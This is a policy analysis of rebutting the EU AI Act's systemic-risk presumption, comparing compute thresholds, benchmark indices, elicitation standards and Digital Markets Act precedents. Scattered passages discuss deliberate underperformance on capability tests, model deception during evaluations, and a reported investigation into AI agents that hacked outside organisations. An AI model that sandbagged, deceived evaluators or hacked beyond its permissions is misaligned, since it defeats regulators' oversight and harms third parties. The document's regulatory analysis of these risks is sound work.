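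If safeguards were enough for an exemption, an exempt developer would no longer have a duty to maintain them. A company could build a good filter, win the exemption and then weaken the filter because customers found it annoying. Anyone who got around the filter or stole the model could still use the capability.

The same reasoning should apply to benchmark results. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will score badly on a hacking test because of that safeguard, even if it has the skills to pass. A developer that wants to show low capability should therefore test a version that doesn't refuse, although the guidelines don't state this explicitly.

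Other arguments seem unlikely to succeed for a model that matches the most capable ones, and the guidelines give no example of one that would. A company could argue that its model has limited reach, since reach is part of the definition of systemic risk. It might, for instance, offer the model only to a few hundred hospital researchers. But the Commission could reply that restricting access is itself a safeguard, and that the model could still cause serious harm if it leaked.

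### A standard that moves with the frontier

The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the standard changes as those models improve. The European Commission says it expects the standard to change as capabilities increase and risks evolve. The Commission compares the developer's model with the most advanced models at the time of notification.

A developer therefore only has to show that its model is clearly behind others, rather than prove that the model cannot do something dangerous, which is very hard. Some flaws in the tests matter less in a comparison, because a badly worded question may lower every model's score about equally. But a comparison also depends on how well the other models were tested, and a developer has much more control over its own model's results than over theirs.

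The two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses described earlier show how much the choice of harness can matter, although the Commission might not choose that benchmark. A model that scored 60% on ARC Prize's Standard harness would look almost equal to GPT-6 Astra on the same harness (62.7%), but about 40 points behind Astra on the Provider Adapter harness (99.9%). A developer trying to rebut the presumption would prefer the second comparison because it makes the model look less capable.

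A fair comparison requires equal effort on both sides, including similar tools, numbers of attempts and reasoning settings. Using the same harness for every model is not always enough, because it can hold back some models more than others. It is better to compare the best results that a serious effort gets from each model. A small developer usually can't produce these for its competitors' models, because it can't fine-tune them or inspect their hidden reasoning, so it may have to rely on published scores. The Commission is better placed to make this comparison because it has the power to evaluate models itself.

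The guidelines also don't specify which models count as the most advanced, how far behind them a model must be, or whether a model must match the leaders in every field or only in one important field. A model that matched the leaders at hacking but was mediocre at most other tasks would be a difficult case and one of the most worrying.

A relative standard also means that a model can leave the category without becoming any less dangerous, because newer models are better. An older Q&A, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), partly justifies this on the grounds that the set of models with systemic risk may change with the state of the art and with society's adaptation to more advanced models. If companies have repaired the software flaws that last year's best model could find, that model is less of a threat. But society may adapt more slowly than AI models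 improve, and the definition of high-impact capabilities does not require the Commission to check whether it has adapted.

Article 52 lets a developer argue against the presumption when it notifies the Commission, but neither the article nor the guidelines provide a way to do so later. If a model is among the best at notification and obsolete two years later, its developer has no explicit procedure for leaving the category. The Commission could raise the threshold for everyone, or the developer could ask to leave, but the Act does not oblige the Commission to respond to such a request.

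### A worked filing

Suppose a company plans a model called Dunlin with 130 billion parameters and 16.7 trillion training tokens. The formula gives 6 × (130 × 10^9) × (16.7 × 10^12), or about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training. The company expects to use another 10^24 FLOP in later training, for a total of 1.4 × 10^25.

The company settles this plan on 1 March 2027, so it must notify the Commission by 15 March. It files on 12 March, giving the total and its calculation, and argues that Dunlin will not have high-impact capabilities. As evidence, it reports that two small versions, trained with 1% and 10% of the planned compute, scored 32 and 44 out of 100 on a set of reasoning, coding and science tests. Each tenfold increase in compute seems to add 12 points, so the company forecasts 56 for the full model. The best model on the market has a published score of 84, which is 28 points higher.

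Pre-training starts on 1 April and runs at a steady pace for 100 days. Total compute passes 10^25 FLOP on 17 June. On the most natural reading of the guidelines, the presumption takes effect and the extra duties begin that day, whether or not the Commission has replied. A careful company would prepare earlier, since the Commission regards the start of pre-training as the start of a model's lifecycle.

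In late June the company receives a draft rejection. The Commission notes that the company tested its small versions with a plain harness and no tools, while the leading model's published score of 84 came from a harness its developer had built for that model. The Commission also doubts a forecast based on only two points. The company responds by testing its small versions and the leading model with both a plain harness and a full one.

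| | Plain harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|
| Version with 1% of the compute | 32 | 36 |
| Version with 10% of the compute | 44 | 52 |
| Forecast for Dunlin | 56 | 68 |
| Leading model | 70 | 84 |
| Gap | 14 | 16 |

With equal effort the gap is 14 or 16 points, about half of what was originally claimed. In August the company finishes Dunlin and tests it with the full harness. It scores 67, close to the forecast of 68, which resolves the Commission's doubt about the extrapolation. By then a competitor has released a model that scores 90, but this shouldn't help the company, because the Commission compares models as of the time of notification.

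The Commission could reasonably decide either way. In the company's favour, Dunlin is 17 points behind the best model of March, and its training compute is only 1.4 times the threshold. Against it, the guidelines don't establish that a 17-point gap is enough, and the company overstated the gap in its first filing. Several models that most people would call advanced might also score around 67. If so, there would be doubt about Dunlin's status, but it wouldn't be obvious.

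If the Commission accepts the arguments on 1 September, the duties that began on 17 June end that day, after about 11 weeks. If it rejects them, the duties continue and the company can go to court. Suppose the Commission accepts them, and in January 2028 the company uses another 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train Dunlin to reason at greater length, raising its score to 80. The company must then notify the Commission again, because the Commission based its decision partly on Dunlin's earlier low score.

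### Models below the threshold

Below 10^25 FLOP, the Commission has to designate a model itself. It can do so if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientific experts. It must use the criteria in Annex XIII. The recital reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* gives as examples the size or quality of the training data, the number of business and individual users, the types of input and output, the model's autonomy and scalability, and its access to tools. The Commission also lists evaluations of the model's capabilities, and in an FAQ about AI agents it says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

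These criteria are broader than compute and would suit many of the models that a compute threshold misses, but a different party has to do the work than under the threshold.

| | Above 10^25 FLOP | Below 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Developer notifies within two weeks | Commission designates the model |
| Point at issue | Whether the model lacks high-impact capabilities or otherwise presents no systemic risk | Whether the model's capabilities or impact equal those of the most advanced models |
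| Main burden | Developer | Commission |
| Start of duties | When the model passes the threshold | When the developer learns of the designation |
| Way out | Arguments filed with the notification | Request for reassessment after at least six months |

A request for reassessment must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. A developer can use it to argue that its model has fallen behind, but not that the Commission tested the model badly. It would have to take that complaint to court.

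The Commission can also designate a model above the threshold if the developer fails to notify the Commission. The duties then date back to when the model met the condition, and the developer may face a fine. Both consequences give developers a reason to notify.

A developer below the threshold has no comparable reason, and may have no duty to notify. The Act is not entirely clear on this. Article 52(1) requires notification of any model that has high-impact capabilities, the condition in Article 51(1)(a), and does not mention compute. The European Commission's summary on the same page likewise refers to "the compute threshold or high-impact capabilities". But under the Commission's guidelines, the only events that currently trigger notification are crossing the compute threshold and making a sufficiently large modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities.

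A developer might train a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP that matches the best in the world. Under the Act, the model would already have systemic risk because of its high-impact capabilities, and its developer would owe the extra duties. But the presumption would not apply, and on the Commission's reading the developer would not have to tell anyone. People outside the company might not know that the duties applied until the Commission investigated.

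The Commission's definition of general-purpose models is more balanced than the Act's presumption of systemic risk. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can still be general-purpose if it is exceptionally versatile, and the Commission expects the developer to determine whether it is. For systemic risk, the developer has to assess its model's capabilities only if it wants to rebut the presumption.

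How long the gap lasts depends on how easily outsiders can recognise a capable model. DeepSeek published its models' parameter counts, token counts and benchmark results, so the AI Office, which enforces these rules within the Commission, could assess them without asking the company for information. It might still decide against designation, since neither V4-Pro nor V4.1-Flash is clearly equivalent to the best models. A capable model would be much harder to identify if its developer kept it private or published only weak scores.

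The delay matters most for models that anyone can download. Recital 112 of the Act explains that early notification is important for these models because the necessary safeguards may be harder to put in place after release. If the Commission designated a downloadable model three months after release, the developer could improve its documentation and monitor later versions, but it could not recall the copies already downloaded.

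### Practice since August 2026

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their availability and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

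The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Mätzler's date may be more reliable because he is a lawyer whose firm represents developers of general-purpose models. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

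Mätzler also writes that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The AI Office therefore seems to have a provisional view of which companies develop such models, but the Commission has not named the recipients.

The EU has since turned its attention to safety incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked both companies in November for more details on how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. These questions concern what developers must do once a model is in the category, so they don't test how a developer can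 get a model out of it.

By early December 2026 the Commission did not appear to have publicly confirmed any designation or any decision on a rebuttal. Article 52(6) requires it to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but no such list seems to be public.

The lack of a publicly known rebuttal is only weak evidence that nobody has tried to rebut the presumption. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish the models in the category, but not its decisions to remove models from it, so a successful rebuttal could leave no public trace. Developers of the strongest models have little reason to try, since a rebuttal would contradict their own marketing. Developers of weaker models may have decided that compliance costs less than a dispute, or may have kept their training compute just under the threshold.

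It is also unclear how thoroughly the AI Office could check a contested filing. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, which had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began (The Brussels Times, *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*). That is a reasonable number of people to examine a few filings, but an equal-effort comparison requires testing several leading models as well as the developer's own, and the same staff also handle incidents and routine supervision.

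In an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises, three civil-society groups (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. A rebuttal relies on both, since the developer supplies the compute estimate and the test scores meant to outweigh it.

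The Commission may face more filings in 2027. Developers of models released in the EU before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission. These models include Llama 3.1 405B and probably most of the others on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP. If their developers wait until the deadline to notify, the Commission will compare the models with the best of 2027, and many developers should easily be able to show that theirs are far behind. A developer that notified in 2025, when its model was among the best, might have no chance to make that argument, even if its model is just as obsolete by 2027.

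The Commission could deal with many of these cases at once by changing the test. Under Article 51(3), it can adjust the compute threshold or add benchmarks through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Experts convened by the Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's in-house science service, have studied how it might do so.

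## European proposals to add benchmark scores to the compute threshold

The Joint Research Centre convened 15 outside experts, who worked from September 2024 to June 2025, and published six studies in October 2025. One proposes an index of benchmark scores to identify high-impact capabilities. Another would add safety benchmarks, and a third reconsiders the compute threshold.

The studies are not binding, and the Joint Research Centre presents them as their authors' opinions, not the Commission's position. But Article 51 of the EU AI Act already calls for assessing high-impact capabilities with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The Commission could therefore adopt an index through a delegated act, or recommend one in its guidelines, without a new law.

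### An index of general capability

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) propose the benchmark index in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. They would first choose benchmarks that are public, widely accepted and need no more than about $1,000 and three days of one skilled person's time to run. Each benchmark should test general ability or a skill that the others miss. It should also not be saturated, meaning that the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum score.

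Their suggested set includes four tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming:

- MMLU-Pro, which has academic questions with ten possible answers each,
- GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour,
- MATH level 5, the hardest level of a set of mathematics problems, and
- HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks.

They would add small parts of SWE-bench Verified, in which a model fixes real software bugs, and MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning engineering. Their worked example leaves these two out.

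The next step is to collect scores for many models, 33 in the example, and put all the benchmarks on a common scale so that a test with widely spread scores doesn't dominate. Principal components analysis, which replaces several related scores with a few combined ones, then gives a weight for each benchmark. If each model is plotted as a point, with one axis for each benchmark, the first principal component is the direction in which the points are most spread out. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so this direction runs roughly from weak models to strong ones, and the team interprets it as general capability.

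The result is a formula, in which G is the score on GPQA Diamond, P on MMLU-Pro, M on MATH level 5 and H on HumanEval, each as a fraction between 0 and 1:

Index = 3.27G + 2.60P + 2.30M + 1.98H − 5.25

The final score is centered so that the average model in the example gets about zero. Once the scores are adjusted for their different spreads, the four benchmarks have nearly equal weights, between 23% and 26%. The team therefore also offers a simpler version, close to a plain average, that they think would lose very little accuracy.

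Finally, the authority chooses a reference model, and any model with an index at least as high counts as having high-impact capabilities. The example uses GPT-4o, which scores 0.99. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | MATH level 5 | HumanEval | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79.2% | 66.2% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 3.11 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 71.4% | 44.9% | 60.3% | 82.3% | 1.11 |
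| GPT-4o (reference) | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9% | 7.1% | 26.5% | 22.6% | −2.66 |

The team calls this a proof of concept with many known failures, so it isn't a reliable ranking, but it shows how an index could disagree with the compute threshold in both directions. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP but scores below the reference model, while Qwen2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP and scores above it. The Commission could remove Llama from the category if it accepted the index as evidence for rebuttal. To cover Qwen, it would have to use the index as a separate criterion for inclusion.

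The choice of reference model matters more than the formula. Nine of the 33 models qualify when the reference is GPT-4o, but only two do when it is OpenAI's o1-preview. Hobbhahn and colleagues treat this choice as a matter of law, policy and risk for the authority to decide, and suggest that o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic reference by July 2025. The authority must therefore still decide which models count as the most advanced, a question the Commission's guidelines leave open, before the index can apply that decision consistently.

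The team removed one benchmark at a time to test whether the ranking depends on the particular benchmarks. The order changed very little, with a rank correlation to the original of between 0.91 and 0.93, where 1 means no change. The ranking as a whole therefore seems stable, but a legal rule depends on results near the cut-off. Mistral Large, at 0.94, was just below GPT-4o. Four more correct answers on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions would have put it above.

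A single index also hides uneven abilities. In the example, the first component accounted for 69% of the variation between models. A model that excelled only at hacking could have a low index, especially as none of the four benchmarks tests that skill.

To save money, the team would test in stages. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further testing. The others would take GPQA Diamond and MATH level 5, with illustrative cut-offs of 40% and 45%, and only those that passed would take the more expensive tests. This makes sense for honest developers, but a dishonest one could avoid the rest by deliberately doing badly on one cheap test.

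Every six months, the authority would replace saturated benchmarks and update the reference score, the list of covered models and the testing instructions. As the reference score rose, some old models would leave the category at each update, without their developers having to file anything. Article 52 doesn't clearly provide such an exit.

### Safeguards against low scores

Hobbhahn and colleagues expect that some developers may try to score badly, either by making the model worse at the tests or by testing it with too little effort. They propose several safeguards:

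- The authority would specify the test procedure. For the four tests in the example, the model would reason step by step, without worked examples in the prompt.
- For tasks that require a model to act as an agent, the harness would need at least a command line, a way to run Python and a tool for editing code.
- Developers could not train on the test questions, whether to raise the score or to lower it. The authority would look for violations through statistical analysis and reports from whistleblowers.
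- The authority could keep some test questions secret.
- If the authority got a substantially better result with the methods the developer claimed to have used, its result would replace the developer's.

They also expect reputation to help, because a low score makes a model look bad to customers. This incentive is weaker for a company that publishes no scores or sells mainly to customers who don't care about these benchmarks.

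The last safeguard in the list is the most useful for a disputed rebuttal, but it covers only results obtained with the same methods. It would expose a developer that misreported its scores but would not help a regulator that got a higher score by using a better method, which is the usual dispute about under-elicitation. The team accepts some under-elicitation in the agent tests and doesn't ask for the best possible harness, because it needs only the differences between models.

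A fixed procedure can also fail without anyone trying to cheat. In the team's example, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 came third from last because it often ran out of tokens before answering. DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained further to make R1, scored 1.83. R1's 49.9% on MMLU-Pro would have ended its assessment at the first stage. The team noticed the problem, and R1's 7.1% on GPQA Diamond was an obvious warning, since guessing would give about 25%. A token limit that lowered a score from 70% to 62% would be much harder to notice.

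In an invented example, a developer trains a model called Plover and tests it with the standard procedure. The regulator then tests it again, adding worked examples to each prompt and allowing Plover several attempts at each question before it gives a final answer.

| | Standard procedure | Extra effort | Effect on the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 70% | 73% | +0.08 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42% | 46% | +0.13 |
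| MATH level 5 | 48% | 54% | +0.14 |
| HumanEval | 86% | 88% | +0.04 |
| Index | 0.75 | 1.14 | +0.39 |

Gains of two to six percentage points take Plover from below GPT-4o's 0.99 to above it. These gains are small compared with the effect of the harness on ARC-AGI-3 scores.

Plover's developer would object that GPT-4o's 0.99 came from the standard procedure. Plover would still be behind if the same extra effort raised GPT-4o's index by 0.39, to 1.38, but ahead if it raised the index by only 0.10, to 1.09. The regulator can't tell which model is ahead without testing GPT-4o with the same extra effort. Under a rule about absolute danger, the regulator could rely on Plover's higher scores alone.

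### Whether the benchmarks still separate models

The four benchmarks in the formula probably do little to distinguish the leading models of 2026. In the team's own data, o3-mini had already scored 97.0% on HumanEval and 95.2% on MATH level 5, close to the limits of both benchmarks. The team thought it plausible that HumanEval had stopped distinguishing frontier models by May 2025, and that MMLU-Pro was almost saturated when models were given elaborate prompts.

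GPQA Diamond had the most room for higher scores. The highest score in the example was 71.7%, and the team called the benchmark clearly unsaturated as of February 2025. By the end of that year, Google reported about 92% for Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI about 92% for GPT-5.2. Neither score is within one point of 100%, so GPQA Diamond would still count as unsaturated under the team's test, even though the two models' scores are nearly the same. The team noted that some questions might be unanswerable or have wrong official answers, which would lower the practical maximum, and it would let the regulator adjust for this.

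The benchmarks can still separate the leaders from old models. Llama 3.1 405B scores 35.9% on GPQA Diamond, far below 92%, and Meta could use that gap to show that Llama is obsolete. But if a moderately weaker model and the best one both score about 92%, the weaker model's developer can't use the test to show that its model is behind. Public test questions can also end up in training data, which raises scores without raising ability. Both problems make rebuttal harder, so they are more likely to keep a weak model in the category than to let a strong one out.

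SWE-bench Verified has deteriorated in a different way. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests, which rejected correct solutions. It also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. Faulty tests lower a model's score and seeing the problems in training raises it, so a regulator could not tell whether a given score was too high or too low. OpenAI published the audit in February 2026, four months after the Joint Research Centre published the proposal, so even a revision every six months might be too slow.

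*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission on the German parliament's lobbying register, supported compute as an imperfect measure for now but asked for a capability-based alternative. It opposed relying fully on benchmarks because they saturate, are quickly replaced and lack standard methods.

### A second trigger for safety benchmarks

Vanschoren, one of the three people behind the index, argues in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks in General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) that a very capable model isn't necessarily dangerous, and that a model behind the frontier can still help someone carry out a cyberattack. He therefore proposes a "dual-trigger" framework that would classify models by both their general capabilities and their harmful tendencies.

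He would apply it in two tiers. Every general-purpose model would first go through a cheap screen of capability benchmarks and efficient tests for manipulation and loss of control. Models that scored low on capability and raised no warning signs would generally need no further testing. The rest would go on to more expensive tests for specific dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Models meant for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis would also go through these tests, whatever their general ability.

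Vanschoren doesn't say exactly how the two triggers would combine. His argument about less capable models implies that a bad safety result alone should be enough. But a model with low general scores would reach the weapons tests only if it had raised a warning about manipulation or loss of control, or if its developer intended it for a sensitive use. A mediocre model with unusual skill in biology could therefore pass the first tier without ever taking the weapons tests, even though the second trigger is meant for such models.

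Safety benchmarks also measure different things. METR's time horizon, which Vanschoren lists under loss of control, measures capability. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how well a model resists prompts that ask for dangerous or illegal output. A developer can improve a model's AILuminate result by training it to refuse, without removing the underlying knowledge. Because the Commission doesn't accept safeguards as a reason for exemption, it could reasonably use a bad result on such a test to bring a model into the category, but should not accept a good result as rebuttal.

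Vanschoren acknowledges that safety benchmarks are immature, cover only some of the relevant risks and lack common standards. Many use questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. He would therefore combine them with red-teaming and review them about every six months. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez, 2025), another study in the collection, proposes also counting how many people use a model directly, since some harms, such as those from bias, grow with use even when the model isn't at the frontier.

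### A higher compute threshold

*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, by Alexander Erben and colleagues (2025), keeps compute as the main signal and recommends raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. They want the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because the authority can examine only a limited number properly and many older models above 10^25 FLOP probably pose no systemic risk. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the 2024 paper that recommended compute as an initial filter, also worked on this study.

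This would remove the presumption from Llama 3.1 405B without Meta having to file anything. But the number of models above any fixed threshold keeps growing. Epoch AI's central projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 already exceeds the team's target. The team expects this growth and suggests reviewing the threshold twice a year, though it also sees advantages in continuous assessment by a permanent expert body. A threshold set automatically at a tenth of the largest known training run would rise as training runs grow, but the team worries that it would make planning harder for developers and that leading companies might time their disclosures to influence it.

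They would not lower the threshold as algorithms improve, because that would bring in many old models. Instead they rely on the Commission's power to designate capable models below it. A higher threshold would therefore leave more work to the Commission. A developer that trained one of the best models in the world with 5 × 10^25 FLOP must now notify the Commission and carry the burden of rebutting the presumption. With a threshold of 10^26, the Commission would have to find the model and justify designating it.

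Erben and colleagues are cautious about replacing compute with benchmarks, for much the same reasons as Heim and Koessler, but suggest that regulators could use a varied set of benchmarks alongside compute.

They also point out that rebuttal may be difficult when a developer notifies the Commission before training, because there is no model to test yet. They recommend an initial notification three to four weeks before training, a fuller one when training ends and another when the model is final. They want to give the authority better information, but the later notifications would also be a natural time for a developer to file test results to support a rebuttal.

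A compute figure is easier to check than a test score, but the check isn't exact. The team would require developers to estimate compute both from hardware records and from the model's design. The two estimates can differ by a factor of two, and the team treats a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence that something is wrong. This check would catch gross under-reporting, but not a developer slightly above the threshold that reported a figure slightly below it.

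### Elicitation under the Code of Practice

The EU's most detailed standard for elicitation is in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Appendix 3.2 requires companies that have signed the Code to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods when they evaluate models. These methods must:

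- minimise under-elicitation,
- minimise deception by the model during the evaluation,
- match what people who might misuse the model could do, and
- match the way the company expects customers to use it.

The institute's examples include adjusting the model's test-time computation, tools, harness, prompts and fine-tuning. This is a much higher standard than the fixed procedure for the benchmark index, which gives the model no worked examples and requires only a reasonable harness. A company following the Code could not rely on a plain harness if a likely attacker would use a better one.

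The Code also requires independent outside evaluators, with exceptions. According to the entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, one exception is for a model that the company can show to be "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The comparison relies partly on benchmark results, so under-elicitation could matter here too, because a company could make its new model look no more capable than the older one by testing it weakly.

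Companies can choose whether to sign the Code. As the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, they may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. Article 55 of the Act, which is binding, requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. Neither Article 55 nor the Code sets a standard for the evidence in a rebuttal.

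The Commission could still apply a similar standard to rebuttals. Article 52 requires "sufficiently substantiated arguments", and the Commission could reasonably decide that a low score on a weak test gives a rebuttal little support. It could say so in its guidelines without changing the Act. If developers must run thorough evaluations to meet their duties, it makes little sense to accept weaker ones as grounds for ending those duties.

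The extra work would often be small, because the duties continue while the Commission considers a rebuttal. A developer whose model has crossed the threshold must therefore evaluate it anyway, and a signatory must do so to the Code's standard. The Commission could ask for those results. Before training, it could ask the developer to apply strong elicitation to the small versions used to forecast the full model's scores.

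The standard would need two changes to fit a rebuttal. First, the Commission would have to make sure that testers had put similar effort into the most advanced models, because a rebuttal compares a model with those, while the Code covers what an attacker could get out of one model. Second, the Commission should require less elicitation when the gap is very large. Meta shouldn't need months of fine-tuning to show that Llama 3.1 405B is behind the best models of 2026. A developer whose model is only slightly behind should have to meet the full standard, because better elicitation is most likely to change the result in close cases.

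## Rebutting numerical thresholds under the EU Digital Markets Act

No rebuttal under the EU AI Act is publicly known, but the European Commission has decided several under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) since 2023. The two laws share some wording, and the Commission's AI guidelines use more of the DMA's wording. The DMA cases therefore give some idea of what an AI developer would have to show.

The DMA regulates gatekeepers, which are companies that run a very large platform that other businesses rely on to reach customers. A gatekeeper must follow rules meant to keep digital markets open to competitors and fair to business users. A gatekeeper that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, according to The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*. The rules apply to particular "core platform services", such as a social network,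 search engine or browser, so the Commission designates both the company and the services the rules cover.

### The thresholds and the way out

Article 3(1) of the DMA sets three requirements for a gatekeeper, and Article 3(2) presumes that a company meets each one if it reaches set numerical thresholds. The table is based on the summary in the EU General Court's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1077/23* (2024).

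| Requirement | Figures that create the presumption |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last year; the same service in at least three member states |
| A service that is an important gateway between businesses and users | At least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last year |
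| An entrenched and durable position, now or in the near future | The same user figures in each of the last three years |

A company has to meet all three requirements to be a gatekeeper, so it can escape by defeating any one of the presumptions.

Under Article 3(5), a company that meets the thresholds can submit arguments with its notification to show that, because of the circumstances in which its service operates, it fails a requirement for gatekeeper status. If the arguments do not "manifestly call into question" the presumptions, the Commission may reject them straight away. If they do, the Commission may open a market investigation, a longer inquiry into whether the company is a gatekeeper.

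The AI Act and the DMA both require "sufficiently substantiated arguments" and allow rebuttal only "exceptionally". The Commission's AI guidelines also take the company's "burden of adducing evidence" from recital 23 of the DMA and the "manifestly" test from Article 3(5).

Under the DMA, the "manifestly" test decides whether a company's argument deserves an investigation. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, pointed out in court that in other cases the Commission had described a higher standard for releasing a company without an investigation. The company's arguments had to show "clearly and comprehensively" that it did not meet a requirement for gatekeeper status. The AI Act has no separate investigation stage, so its guidelines use the "manifestly" test to decide whether a model leaves the systemic-risk category, although the test was designed to identify arguments worth investigating.

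### The Commission's decisions

Seven companies notified the Commission by the first deadline, 3 July 2023. The Commission announced its decisions on them that September and the results of its investigations in February 2024. It decided a second group of cases in May and October 2024.

| Service | Company | Result of the rebuttal | Approximate time from filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Alphabet | Accepted at once | 9 weeks |
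| Outlook.com | Microsoft | Accepted at once | 9 weeks |
| Samsung Internet Browser | Samsung | Accepted at once | 9 weeks |
| TikTok Ads | ByteDance | Accepted at once | 10 weeks |
| X Ads | X | Accepted at once | 10 weeks |
| iMessage | Apple | Accepted after investigation | 7 months |
| Bing | Microsoft | Accepted after investigation | 7 months |
| Edge | Microsoft | Accepted after investigation | 7 months |
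| Microsoft Advertising | Microsoft | Accepted after investigation | 7 months |
| X | X | Accepted after investigation | 7 months |
| TikTok | ByteDance | Rejected | 9 weeks |

Ten of these 11 rebuttals succeeded, five of them after an investigation of about five months. That is a high rate for a route the law reserves for exceptional cases. But the true rate is probably lower, because successful rebuttals take a service off the list and attract attention, while arguments the Commission rejects may appear only inside a long designation decision. Companies also choose which services to contest, and have little reason to file for the ones that obviously qualify.

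Most designations did not lead to a court case. The Commission designated 22 services of six companies in September 2023 and added Booking.com the following May (Kroet, 2024, *TikTok must comply with EU Digital Markets Act*). South China Morning Post's *Apple loses challenges against EU rules to curb Big Tech* (2026) names ByteDance, Meta and Apple as companies that have gone to court over the DMA. Together they contested at least four of the 22 designations.

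| Service | Company | Main ground |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | ByteDance | The company had rebutted the presumptions |
| Messenger | Meta | Messenger is part of Facebook, not a separate service |
| Marketplace | Meta | It mainly serves private buyers and sellers, not businesses |
| App Store | Apple | The stores on different Apple devices are separate services |

Meta's and Apple's objections concern where one service ends and another begins, or how a service is classified. An AI developer that claimed to have spread its compute across several models would raise a similar dispute.

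Apple lost its challenges in July 2026. Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026) reported a ruling partly in Meta's favour that June, though The Straits Times still listed Messenger and Marketplace as contested in October. The Commission had removed Marketplace from its list in April 2025, after finding that it had fewer than 10,000 business users. A service can thus lose its designation when its user numbers fall, whereas the AI Act gives developers no explicit way to remove the classification from an obsolete model above the compute threshold.

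### ByteDance's case

TikTok had 125 million users in the EU in 2022, almost three times the threshold. ByteDance notified the Commission on 3 July 2023 but claimed that TikTok was a video-sharing platform and not a social network, that it had not met the user thresholds for the required three years, and that ByteDance had rebutted the presumptions in any case. The Commission sent its preliminary views on 26 July, ByteDance replied on 2 August, and the Commission designated ByteDance a gatekeeper on 5 September without opening an investigation. ByteDance had dropped the first two claims by the time the case reached the EU General Court, so the court had to decide only whether its rebuttal was good enough.

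ByteDance argued that raising "doubts", or producing evidence that was persuasive at first sight, should be enough to get an investigation. The court disagreed, reading "exceptionally" and "manifestly" together as a high standard. Under that standard, the company must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumptions are in question, but need not disprove them conclusively. The court noted that the Commission had once asked for "convincing" evidence, but found that the Commission had applied the right test in practice.

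The court also corrected the Commission on what counts as evidence, holding that arguments need not be numerical as long as they relate directly to one of the presumptions. Recital 23 excludes economic arguments about market definition or a company's efficiency. The court agreed that the Commission could set aside ByteDance's general claims that designating a challenger would defeat the law's purpose, because they did not address any particular presumption.

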